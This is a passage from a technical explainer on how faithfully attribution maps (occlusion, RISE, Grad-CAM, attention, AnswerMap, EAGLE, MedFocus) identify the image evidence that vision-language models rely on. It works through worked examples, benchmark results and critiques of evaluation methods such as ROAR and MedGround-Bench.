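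| Signs left in the picture | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 |
| Left only | 0.98 |
| Right only | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

The answer depends on the pair of signs, since removing both lowers its probability by 0.93. But an occlusion map removes one sign at a time, so it gives each a score of 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, the same as a patch of sky.

RISE can detect both signs because it sometimes removes them together. Suppose for simplicity that each mask keeps or removes a whole sign with equal probability. Every mask that keeps the left sign gives 0.98, so the left sign scores 0.98, and so does the right. A patch of sky scores the average over all masks. Three quarters of the masks keep at least one sign, so this average is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.75. The difference between the sign and sky scores shrinks as the number of signs grows. With five signs, the sky would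 score 0.95, and random variation between masks could easily hide the difference.

When evidence is redundant, even a correct map can have a deletion curve that starts flat. If the map marks exactly the two signs, the curve stays flat until the second sign is removed. A map that marks only one sign can have a poor deletion curve and an excellent insertion curve, because either sign alone is enough for the model to answer "yes".

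A researcher could remove regions in pairs, but an image divided into 64 regions has 2,016 pairs, and the evidence might appear in three regions, so removing any two would still leave a copy. Testing every combination of regions would take 2⁶⁴ runs.

### What to put in the gap

An area removed from an image has to be filled with other pixel values, unlike a word dropped from a sentence. The model's answer may then change because the new content is strange.

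In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be. They blacked out small square patches in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50 classifier. For a photograph of a flatworm, the classifier gave a wrong label whether they covered the most important patches, the least important or a random selection. One of the labels was "crossword puzzle", which fits the scattered black squares. With a quarter of each picture covered, most of the labels had little to do with the original objects.

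This bias can make a deletion test worthless. Jain and colleagues blacked out regions of images according to four maps: one made for the ResNet being tested, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for a different type of network, and a random one. All four maps led to changes in the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, because the effect of the black patches hid any difference between the maps.

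Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can run with some patches missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a vision transformer instead of blacking them out, its predictions changed fastest when they followed the map made for that network, and few changed when they followed the random map. With a vision-language model, a researcher would have to drop the patches before the visual encoder mixes them.

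Many models accept only complete pictures, so the researcher has to choose a fill:

- **Grey or black** removes the texture but leaves a sharp outline. The shape of what remains can also mislead a model. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a picture on a plain background may look like a balloon.
- **Blur** avoids sharp edges but keeps the colours and rough shapes. A blurred strawberry is still a red patch, so blur is a poor way to test an answer about colour.
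- **Inpainting** fills the gap with generated content that fits its surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed it because blurred and noisy pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built it into three existing attribution methods and improved their scores on deletion and object localisation.

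An inpainted fill can also affect the answer. If a researcher removes a stop sign from its pole, the inpainting model may draw another sign there, and the researcher could then learn nothing about the original sign from an unchanged answer. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) compares captions for original and inpainted photographs. Even in inpainted pictures that looked coherent, small flaws led the captioning model to name different objects or attributes.

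Researchers can limit the effect of the fill in several ways. Liang, Huang and colleagues report results after removing 10, 20 and 30 percent of a picture, because a larger mask can itself affect the score more than the loss of the evidence it covers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes correcting a model's outputs with a calibrator fitted to inputs with missing parts. This improved explanations from two removal-based methods. A simpler check is to cover a random region of the same size and shape with the same fill. If that changes the answer nearly as often, the chosen region has no special importance. Repeating the test with a second fill also helps, since grey and blur disturb a picture in different ways.

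### Retraining after the removal

An early way to address the replacement problem was to train a new model on pictures with the same kind of gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called this ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a map to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a new classifier from scratch. If its accuracy fell, the removed pixels had contained information about the class that the remaining ones lacked.

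A test with random pixels shows the reason for retraining the model. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.7 percent on intact ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent when 90 percent of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar look, not from lost information. Measured by accuracy after retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

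ROAR can't test whether a particular model used a particular region, because it measures the accuracy of a newly trained model. Suppose the original classifier recognised cats by their whiskers, and a faithful map marks the whiskers. When the whiskers are removed, a new classifier can learn to use the ears instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant evidence. Training a new copy of a large vision-language model for every map would also take far too much computation.

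The gaps can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that an accurate map highlights removes the object, but the new classifier can still infer the answer from the position of the gap. The paper's alternative, ROAD, makes the gaps harder to detect by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours and adding noise. It needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 percent.

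ROAR and ROAD still favour certain shapes of removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, probably because the pixels removed using a blurred map form solid blocks. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained classifier was 71 percent accurate after random pixels covering half of each picture were removed, but only 28 percent accurate after a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Both removals were chosen without any knowledge of the model, so random blocks are a stricter baseline than random pixels for a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's.

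### Searching for a compact set of regions

EAGLE, a method from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, looks for a small set of regions that is both sufficient and necessary for the words a vision-language model has generated. It divides the picture into about 64 regions that follow visible edges. For a set of regions S from the whole picture V, and the chosen words $y_t$, it computes

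$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

The first sum is high if the model would generate the words from S alone, and the second is high if it would not generate them from the rest of the picture. The question and the earlier words of the answer stay fixed. EAGLE starts with an empty set, adds the region that raises F most, and repeats this until it has ranked every region.

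This handles the two stop signs well. If each sign fits in one region, a patch of sky scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 and either sign scores 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00, so EAGLE chooses a sign first. Adding the other sign raises the score to 0.98 + 0.95 = 1.93, so EAGLE chooses it second.

On captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE had an insertion area of 0.701 and a deletion area of 0.460, compared with 0.560 and 0.507 for IGOS++, a gradient-based method. EAGLE searches for regions that do well on almost exactly these tests, so its lead is expected. The scores are more useful as an indication of how well any map could do, and Chen and colleagues describe the method as clarifying a potential upper bound. The search is slow because ranking 64 regions means evaluating 2,080 candidate sets. Each caption took about 436 seconds, compared with 63 for IGOS++. However, EAGLE needed only 18 gigabytes of graphics memory,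 while IGOS++ needed 97.

EAGLE also estimates how far each word depends on the picture as opposed to language priors, meaning expectations from the question, the earlier words and parametric knowledge. Comparing the word's probability with and without the picture can mislead, because the probability may rise as some regions appear and fall again as others do. EAGLE instead follows the probability as it adds regions in ranked order. Let $p_r$ be the probability after the first r regions:

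$$I = \sum_r \big(p_r - \min_j p_j\big)$$

If the probability never changes, the score is 0, which suggests that the word came from language priors. A high score suggests that it came from the picture. But the paper's pseudocode adds up $\max_j p_j - p_r$ instead, which can change which of two words appears to depend more on the picture. For a word whose probability goes 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, the formula gives 2.4 and the pseudocode gives 0.8. For one that goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, the formula gives 0.8 and the pseudocode gives 2.4.

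A low score is also ambiguous when the image supports the word the model would have chosen anyway. If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.70 when shown one uninformative region and 0.95 when shown the whole strawberry, the score has little room to rise. The model may have used the image fully, even though the image added little to its answer.

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE on wrong answers about whether an object was present. They searched for the regions that kept the model from answering correctly and removed them until it answered correctly. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard, for example, the search identified a surfboard. The replacement problem appeared again with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had missed a truck. After the removal, it answered "yes" but described the truck as partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The answer may have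 changed because the removal took away something distracting, or because the black shape suggested that something was hidden behind it.

Adding one region at a time can also miss the best set. Suppose each of the two stop signs covers two regions, and the model cannot recognise half a sign. No single region is sufficient, and removing any one region leaves the other sign intact, so at the first step all four regions score the same as the sky. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* presents TRACE, which instead tries random sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones and samples more sets like them. Removing the set it found corrected 94 percent of the wrong answers tested for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, a search that tries many masks may find some that change an answer by accident, so a correction does not prove that the removed regions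 caused the error.

### Showing one strip at a time

AnswerMap reverses the procedure by showing the model one part of the picture and hiding the rest. *AnswerMap* (2026), by a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Edge Hill University, describes the method as follows:

1. Cut the picture into K horizontal bands and, separately, K vertical bands. The usual K is 8.
2. Show the model each band alone, tell it that the band comes from a larger picture, and ask whether the thing described in the query is present, with "yes" or "no" as the only permitted answers.
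3. Read the logits of "yes" and "no" for the first word of the reply and turn them into a probability, the yes/no posterior:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

4. Multiply the probability of each row by that of each column. This operation, the outer product, gives every cell of the grid a score:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If a strawberry lies where the second row crosses the fifth column, the model should confidently answer "yes" for both bands. If the row's probability is 0.9 and the column's is 0.8, their shared cell scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with a probability of 0.05 scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

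AnswerMap takes 16 runs of the model to produce a map of 8 by 8 cells. Occlusion on the same grid takes 65, one for each cell and one for the intact picture. Occlusion tests whether a cell is necessary when everything else remains visible, while AnswerMap tests whether a band is sufficient for the model to recognise what the query describes. AnswerMap would give each of the two stop signs a high score, because the other sign cannot compensate for it from outside the band.

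This sufficiency applies to the yes/no question about the band, which may differ from the question the researcher wants to explain. A model that answers "red" only because the question contains "strawberry" can still recognise the strawberry in a band, and the map will mark it. The team argues that a location read from the map must come from the picture, because the text is the same for every band. This argument is sound for the map, but it does not show that the original answer also came from the picture.

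Bands also need enough context to be recognisable. On a scale where 0 is chance, a map's agreement with the model's own pointing rose from 0.75 with two bands in each direction to 1.46 with six, then fell to 0.22 with 40. To combine context with detail, the team multiplies maps from grids of different sizes, such as 3 by 3 and 5 by 5, which together also take 16 runs. Relations between objects are harder. If a cup is on the left of a picture and a laptop is on the right, no vertical band contains both, so none can show by itself that the cup is to the left of the laptop.

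### False peaks when two objects match

Rows and columns do not always determine where an object is. Suppose one stop sign is at the top left of a picture and another at the bottom right. With three bands in each direction, the model gives the first and last rows a probability of 0.9 and the middle row 0.1, and does the same for the columns. The map is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.09 & 0.81 \\ 0.09 & 0.01 & 0.09 \\ 0.81 & 0.09 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

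All four corners score 0.81, although two of them are empty. Multiplying several grids together does not remove these false peaks, because the result is still one row profile times one column profile. Showing the model each bright cell alone would distinguish the signs from the empty corners, but it would take a few more runs. Two objects in the same row cause no false peaks, since their columns cross only one bright row.

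The team ran AnswerMap on GPT-6-sol, a closed model, using only the token probabilities that its interface returns. For the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", an 8 by 8 grid marked two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids, which took 58 calls, narrowed the map to the truck with the right number. In another picture, the map marked both of two matching keyboards and nothing between them. These examples show that the method runs on a closed model, but the team reports faithfulness measurements only for open models.

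### Deleting the region that AnswerMap marks

To test the maps, the team took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, replaced the eight highest-scored of 64 cells with grey, and asked again. TextVQA contains questions about text in pictures, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

| How the cells were chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
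|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Gradient relevance is the propagation method from Chefer and colleagues. With blur instead of grey, the TextVQA figures were 54.0 for AnswerMap and 49.0 for occlusion, so the result does not depend on one fill. The low figure for random cells suggests that grey squares alone rarely change an answer.

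AnswerMap's lead over occlusion almost disappears on other models. On TextVQA, AnswerMap scored 51.1 percent and occlusion 50.3 percent with Qwen3-VL-8B. The scores were 45.8 and 45.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-30B, and 50.4 and 50.0 percent with InternVL3.5-8B. With 400 questions, a gap of 0.8 points is about three answers. AnswerMap's more reliable advantage is speed. It took 0.4 seconds to produce a map for Qwen3-VL-4B, while occlusion took 1.8 seconds.

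Deleting part of a picture can change an answer even when the model did not need the picture to give it. The team separated the questions for which Qwen3-VL-4B needed the picture from those whose answers stayed the same when the entire picture was deleted. Deleting the marked cells changed 57.4 percent of the answers in the first group and 22.0 percent in the second, where deleting random cells changed only 2.4 percent. A model that can guess a brand name without the picture may, when only the brand name is deleted, read out another word that is still visible. The highest value in a map did not help distinguish the two groups, so a bright map is not evidence that the model needed the picture.

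### Agreement with the model's own pointing

The team's other test asks the model to point at the object and checks whether the point falls where the map's scores are high. AUC here means the probability that the map scores the cell containing the point above a random cell, rather than the area under a deletion curve. Chance is 0.5. On RefCOCOg, a set of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, the AUC was 0.85 for the map that combines the 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 grids, and 0.82 for the 8 by 8 map. Gradient relevance scored 0.66 and occlusion 0.65. The best attention layer scored 0.38, which is below chance, because much of the attention goes to attention sinks.

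High agreement shows that two ways of finding where the model locates something give similar results. The map also depends on the picture. With a blank picture, the AUC was exactly 0.5, and with another example's picture it was 0.48. This rules out a map that simply favours the centre or another fixed place.

The map and the model's own pointing can agree and both be wrong, because a model that mistakes one truck for another may make the same mistake in both tasks. When they disagree, the error may be in the pointing rather than the map. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, often failed to give a usable point, and its pointing hit the correct object in 46.7 percent of cases, compared with 57.7 percent for the score-weighted average position of its map.

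Agreement also doesn't show what another answer depended on. Qwen3-VL-4B's pointing was correct for 94.5 percent of the RefCOCOg phrases, so for this model the test is nearly the same as checking whether a map marks the named object, which is close to a test of plausibility. A researcher who wants to know whether the answer "red" came from the picture has to change the strawberry and ask for its colour again.

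## How well the maps identify the evidence a model used

A mask from SAM can confirm that the bright area of a Grad-CAM map falls on the strawberry in a picture. People often conclude from such a map that the model used the strawberry to answer "red". That conclusion also assumes that the answer depends on the areas with high values, which the mask cannot show.

How much a bright strawberry counts as evidence depends on how often the map would be bright there anyway. Suppose a method marks the strawberry in 90 percent of the cases where the answer depends on it, and in 80 percent of the cases where the model took "red" from the question. Someone who thought both explanations equally likely before seeing the map should afterwards give dependence a probability of

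$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

This person has learned almost nothing from the map. If the method marked the strawberry in only 10 percent of the cases where the answer did not depend on it, the probability of dependence would rise to 0.90. A method that always marks the most prominent object would therefore produce convincing maps but be useless for this inference.

Testing a method requires pictures for which researchers know what the answer depended on, without having used a map to find out.

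### Chest X-rays with verified evidence

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such pictures, MedGround-Bench, in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They chose chest X-rays because boxes that experts drew around findings are publicly available, as is RadEdit, an inpainting model that can repaint one region of an X-ray.

They took 6,170 questions from three datasets, all in the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" Each question asks about a finding that an expert marked, so the correct answer is always "yes". For each of six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, they kept a question only if it passed three checks:

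1. The model answered "yes" for the original X-ray.
2. The answer changed after RadEdit repainted the marked region without the finding.
3. The answer stayed the same after RadEdit repainted everything outside the region, once without the finding and once without any abnormality.

In the samples that pass, the marked region is necessary for the answer, and changing the rest of the picture does not affect the answer. Xiong and colleagues ended up with 3,940 samples. The model answers directly in 1,880 of them and first reasons step by step in the other 2,060. Each sample is specific to one model, because the same X-ray can pass with one model and fail with another.

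In direct mode, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and only about one in ten of those correct answers passed both editing checks. Gemma3-4B answered 85 percent of the questions from the ImaGenome dataset correctly, but only 3 percent of the questions passed both checks. A model that tends to say "yes" whatever the X-ray shows would produce this pattern. Most correct answers were not shown to depend on the areas inside the expert boxes, so scoring maps against those boxes for every correct answer would have been misleading.

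With a pass rate this low, chance could also account for some of the passes. If each edit independently had a 12 percent chance of flipping an answer, wherever the edit fell, about 9 percent of correct answers (0.12 × 0.88 × 0.88) would pass without depending on the region. Whatever the chance of a flip, independent random flips can produce a pass rate of at most 15 percent. MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma 3, passed on 34 percent of its correct answers for ImaGenome, so chance alone cannot explain its result. Chance passes could make up a larger share for the general models, and they would lower every method's score.

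### Eleven methods against the verified regions

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods. Three use attention alone, four use gradients, two prompt the model to identify the evidence, and two cover parts of the picture. They applied Grad-CAM to each model's internal states at the layer whose maps best matched the expert boxes on 144 separate questions.

To compare a map with the expert boxes, Xiong and colleagues kept roughly the brightest tenth of its non-zero pixels, drew a box around each connected bright area, and discarded tiny areas. Besides IoU, they measured precision, the share of the predicted area that lies inside the expert region, and recall, the share of the expert region that the predicted area covers. The table shows percentages for direct answers, including those of MedFocus, which they designed.

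| Method | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | VinDR-CXR IoU | VinDR-CXR precision | PadChest-GR IoU | PadChest-GR precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
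| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 33.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |

Gradient-weighted attention seems to be the best of the older methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but its scores have a trivial explanation. Its recall was between 99.9 and 100 percent on all three datasets, and its IoU equalled its precision. The two are equal when the predicted area P contains the whole expert region R:

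$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P \cup R|} = \frac{|R|}{|P|} = \text{precision}$$

The boxes contained practically every expert region, including the small ones in VinDR-CXR, so they must have covered almost the entire picture. The method's precision is therefore the share of the picture that the expert regions occupy, which is about 39 percent in ImaGenome, 8 percent in VinDR-CXR and 23 percent in PadChest-GR.

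Boxes placed at random would have a precision about equal to these shares, and Grad-CAM's precision was only 3 to 6 percentage points higher. Findings on a chest X-ray are rarely at the edge of the picture, so a map that favoured the middle might do as well. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, Grad-CAM also had a lower IoU than boxes around nearly everything.

Occlusion did better than its IoU suggests. Its precision was well above the baseline on every dataset, and almost three times the baseline on VinDR-CXR. Its IoU was low partly because it marked small parts of large regions. If a model recognises a disease from one corner of a lung, a faithful map marks only that corner and so has a low IoU with a box around the whole lung. The editing checks don't rule this out, because they verify only that the answer depends on something inside the expert box.

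The older methods did no better when the models reasoned before answering. Grad-CAM++'s IoU fell from 30.5 to 23.7 percent on ImaGenome. When asked for the coordinates of their evidence, the models located it less accurately than most maps did, with an IoU of 8.2 percent on ImaGenome and 2.5 percent on VinDR-CXR for direct answers.

### Covering one part of the anatomy at a time

MedFocus uses parts of the body instead of small patches, so it must locate 11 parts, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, in each new X-ray. It starts from a normal X-ray with known anatomy and uses optimal transport, which looks for the least movement of brightness needed to make one picture match the other. MedFocus also lets some brightness appear or vanish, because diseases such as fluid around the lungs change how much of the picture is bright. MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, then refines the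 outlines.

MedFocus blacks out the box around each part in turn, and also around four left-right pairs such as both lungs. Like Kang, Han and colleagues, it adds up the drops in the log-probability of the original answer's tokens, but it ignores tokens that become more likely. With x for the original picture, x̃ for the picture without part c, and q for the question, the effect of the part is

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\Big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\Big)$$

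The part or pair with the largest effect becomes the explanation. If no part has much effect, MedFocus marks the whole picture.

A black box over part of an image can change a model's answer simply because it looks unusual, so Xiong and colleagues also blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere in the X-ray. The original answer had an average probability of 0.22 with the selected part covered and 0.57 with the other area covered. The selected part therefore mattered more to the answer than the other area did.

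Segmentation quality also affected the results. The average IoU was 37.9 percent with the combination of optimal transport and MedSAM, 30.9 percent with anatomical masks from SAM 3, and 27.7 percent with boxes from Grounding DINO. The boxes covered nearly all of the expert regions, but most of their area lay outside those regions.

MedFocus had an advantage on ImaGenome because the 11 anatomical parts it chooses from come from that dataset. ImaGenome's boxes outline parts of the anatomy, and 767 of the 804 retained samples involve the lungs, so MedFocus chose among shapes much like the correct answers. A rule that always marked both lungs might also do well there. MedFocus can't outline a small nodule, only the lung that contains it. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions are much smaller, its IoU was 14.9 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for occlusion, but occlusion was more precise.

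### How far the X-ray result generalises

The fixed brightness threshold seems to penalize maps with small bright spots, so Xiong and colleagues tuned it for three methods, separately for each model. The average IoU rose from 14.0 to 25.3 percent for attention, from 13.2 to 26.4 for integrated gradients, and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. Recall rose and precision fell for all three. The average for gradient-weighted attention, whose boxes covered almost the whole picture, works out to 26.3 percent. The three tuned methods therefore scored about the same as a box around the whole picture.

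The threshold for Grad-CAM was not tuned, but tuning would probably have helped it less than the other methods. Lower thresholds helped those methods mainly by raising recall, and Grad-CAM's average recall was already 77 percent.

Drawing boxes around the bright areas may have hurt Grad-CAM's scores more. The threshold keeps roughly a tenth of the pixels, but Grad-CAM's boxes covered 81 percent of the expert regions in ImaGenome, which occupy about two fifths of the picture. The boxes must have been much larger than the bright areas inside them, as happens when a bright area is long, curved or full of gaps. Grad-CAM's scores therefore partly reflect the boxes rather than the map. Comparing the map's average value inside and outside the expert region would avoid this problem.

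Grad-CAM's results also varied widely between models. On Lingshu-7B, a medical model that Xiong and colleagues tested separately, its recall on ImaGenome was 11 percent and its IoU was 8.9 percent. MedFocus reached an IoU of 64.8 percent on the same samples. So a Grad-CAM setup that marks most of the image for one model may mark a few small areas for another.

In ImaGenome, the editing checks favoured findings that span several regions over those confined to one. Findings that span more than two parts of the anatomy made up 27.8 percent of the original questions and 44.7 percent of the retained ones, because RadEdit repaints all the marked regions of a finding together. The checks do exclude answers that rest on evidence outside the expert boxes, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, and answers for which a second copy of the evidence lies elsewhere. Maps should do worse on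 these excluded cases than on the retained ones, which makes the poor results more worrying.

The restriction to X-rays is a stronger reason for caution. X-rays are grey and their findings have soft edges, while photographs contain separate objects with clear outlines. The general models also had trouble answering the X-ray questions at all. In the deletion tests in *AnswerMap*, deleting the cells that gradient relevance ranked highest in photographs changed answers about four times as often as deleting random cells. Grad-CAM may be more useful on photographs than MedGround-Bench suggests, but this would need to be tested for each new model.

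MedGround-Bench also does not measure how often a method marks a region that did not matter, which was the 80 percent in the strawberry example. In all its samples, the answer depends on the marked region, so the scores measure only how often a method finds evidence that mattered.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Another common reading treats the shape of a map as a measure of trust: a model that concentrates on one spot must know what it is looking at. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They averaged the attention from the answer tokens to the image patches and measured its sharpness in two ways. One was the number of separate clusters that receive high attention. The other was the entropy, where m is the share of attention that patch s receives:

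$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one patch and highest if every patch gets the same share.

Across 3,090 questions, the number of clusters and entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001 and −0.012). Pooling different kinds of questions can hide a relationship, because a question about a chair calls for a narrower focus than "Is this a rainy day?" Many correct answers to questions about the whole scene did come with scattered attention. But the measures were also no better than chance at predicting correctness on POPE alone, where every question asks whether an object is present.

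These measures do not depend on where the attention falls. A tight cluster on the wrong object counts as sharp, so attention to the right object could still predict a correct answer. Mann and colleagues gave a small neural network LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, and it distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. The maps thus contain some information about correctness that their sharpness does not capture. A classifier trained on the model's internal states from a single layer reached an AUC of 0.956.

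One of their examples shows why a map can mislead even when it highlights the relevant object. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma focused on the dog and wrongly answered "no". The map would show a user that the model had attended to the dog, but the question was about the collar.

Masking the 30 percent of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features even though its shape does not predict correctness. However, they give no figure for masking 30 percent of the patches at random, which might also lower accuracy by several points. The drop therefore shows that these models needed some of the masked patches, but not that high attention is a good way to find them.

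Asking a question repeatedly was a better way to decide whether to trust an answer than looking at attention. Mann and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed. Agreement had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, and when all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8 percent of the time. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that earlier work had already established that attention is a weak explanation and that repeated answers are useful. But agreement does not identify the source of an answer, because a model that has memorised "red" may give it ten times without using the picture.

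### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues tested the location of attention rather than its shape. They found that deep layers attend to the marked evidence even when the answer is wrong. The model may have read the region correctly but answered from something else, such as its parametric knowledge, or it may have used the region and misread it. For example, if a model reads "$18" on a receipt as "$13", its wrong answer depends entirely on the region it attended to. Covering the price and asking again would distinguish the two explanations, because the answer should change only if the model had misread the price.

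Liu and colleagues tried a different intervention, which made the attended area stand out. They first found the layers whose attention best matched human-marked evidence, using about 100 examples. For each new question, they averaged the attention of those layers, smoothed the result and darkened the rest of the picture:

$$\text{new pixel} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big) \times \text{old pixel}$$

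Here e is the smoothed attention at that location, and α, set to 0.5, is the brightness that remains where there is no attention. Across eight models and four datasets about text in pictures, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is weak evidence that models fail to use evidence they have already located, because the highlights came from another model. Liu and colleagues could not extract attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models because of technical problems, so they darkened those models' images according to Qwen2.5-VL's attention. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, which received highlights based on their own attention, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. This fits the idea that some evidence was available inside the model but had too little influence on the answer. Darkening may also have helped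 by hiding distracting text.

The same experiments included AGLA, a method that uses Grad-CAM to decide which parts of the picture to hide. Its maps separated human-marked evidence from other patches with an AUC of 68 to 81 percent, compared with 79 to 85 percent for the selected attention layers. AGLA also raised accuracy, though by less than using the attention layers did. But a map can help locate the answer in a picture, and so improve accuracy, without showing what produced the model's original answer.

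*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch when models compare two nearly identical pictures. In individual examples, the attention maps marked the object that differed while the model described the wrong change. The paper's broader measurements are consistent with this. GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed in 92.5 percent of the pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3 percent for how well its written reasoning matched the visual evidence. Part of that gap would exist even if the model used everything it saw, because noticing a change is easier than describing it.

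### An attention map trained to guide the answer

The strongest result in favour of attention comes from a model built to rely on it. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds a separate visual grounder module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The resulting system, DLR, works in a loop. The language model writes what to check in the picture, the grounder uses that text to guide its attention over the picture and returns 32 vectors, and the language model continues its reasoning with those vectors as additional input.

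One test of the grounder's attention used V*, a benchmark about small details and the relative positions of objects. DLR answered 83.8 percent of the questions correctly when the pictures were intact. Masking the regions with the highest attention lowered accuracy to 36.5 percent, a drop of 47.3 points. Masking the same number of random regions lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points.

High values in this map clearly tended to mark something the answers depended on. The map differs in several ways from those that Mann and colleagues studied. The grounder's output feeds directly into the reasoning, and training rewarded DLR for correct answers. Unlike ordinary attention, the grounder was also rewarded for attending to the same places as a separate image-text model, so it learned to mark what the text describes.

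The result also depends on the benchmark, because a small detail is easy to cover completely and random regions are likely to miss it. Using a detector to find and cover the object named in the question might have caused a similar drop without any information about DLR, so a comparison with object masks is needed to show that the attention map adds anything to them.

### Training models to look at the right regions

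Researchers had tried to make models depend on the right regions well before current vision-language models existed. In 2019, two methods called HINT and SCR trained question-answering models so that their gradients matched regions that people considered important. Both used a simple gradient map, which adds up the gradients of an answer's probability with respect to all the features of a region v:

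$$S(a, v) = \sum_d \frac{\partial P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question})}{\partial v_d}$$

HINT penalised the model when its ranking of the regions differed from the human ranking. SCR penalised it when an unimportant region had more influence on the correct answer than an important one.

HINT and SCR seemed to work on VQA-CPv2, a dataset designed so that the common answers to its test questions differ from those to its training questions. A model that has learned to say "red" whenever a question mentions a certain object will therefore often be wrong. A standard model's accuracy was 40.1 percent on its own, 48.2 percent with HINT and 49.1 percent with SCR.

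In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. When they inverted the human scores, so that training favoured irrelevant regions, accuracy was 48.0 percent for HINT and 49.2 percent for SCR. With random scores, it was 48.1 and 49.1 percent. Choosing new random scores in every round of training made no noticeable difference.

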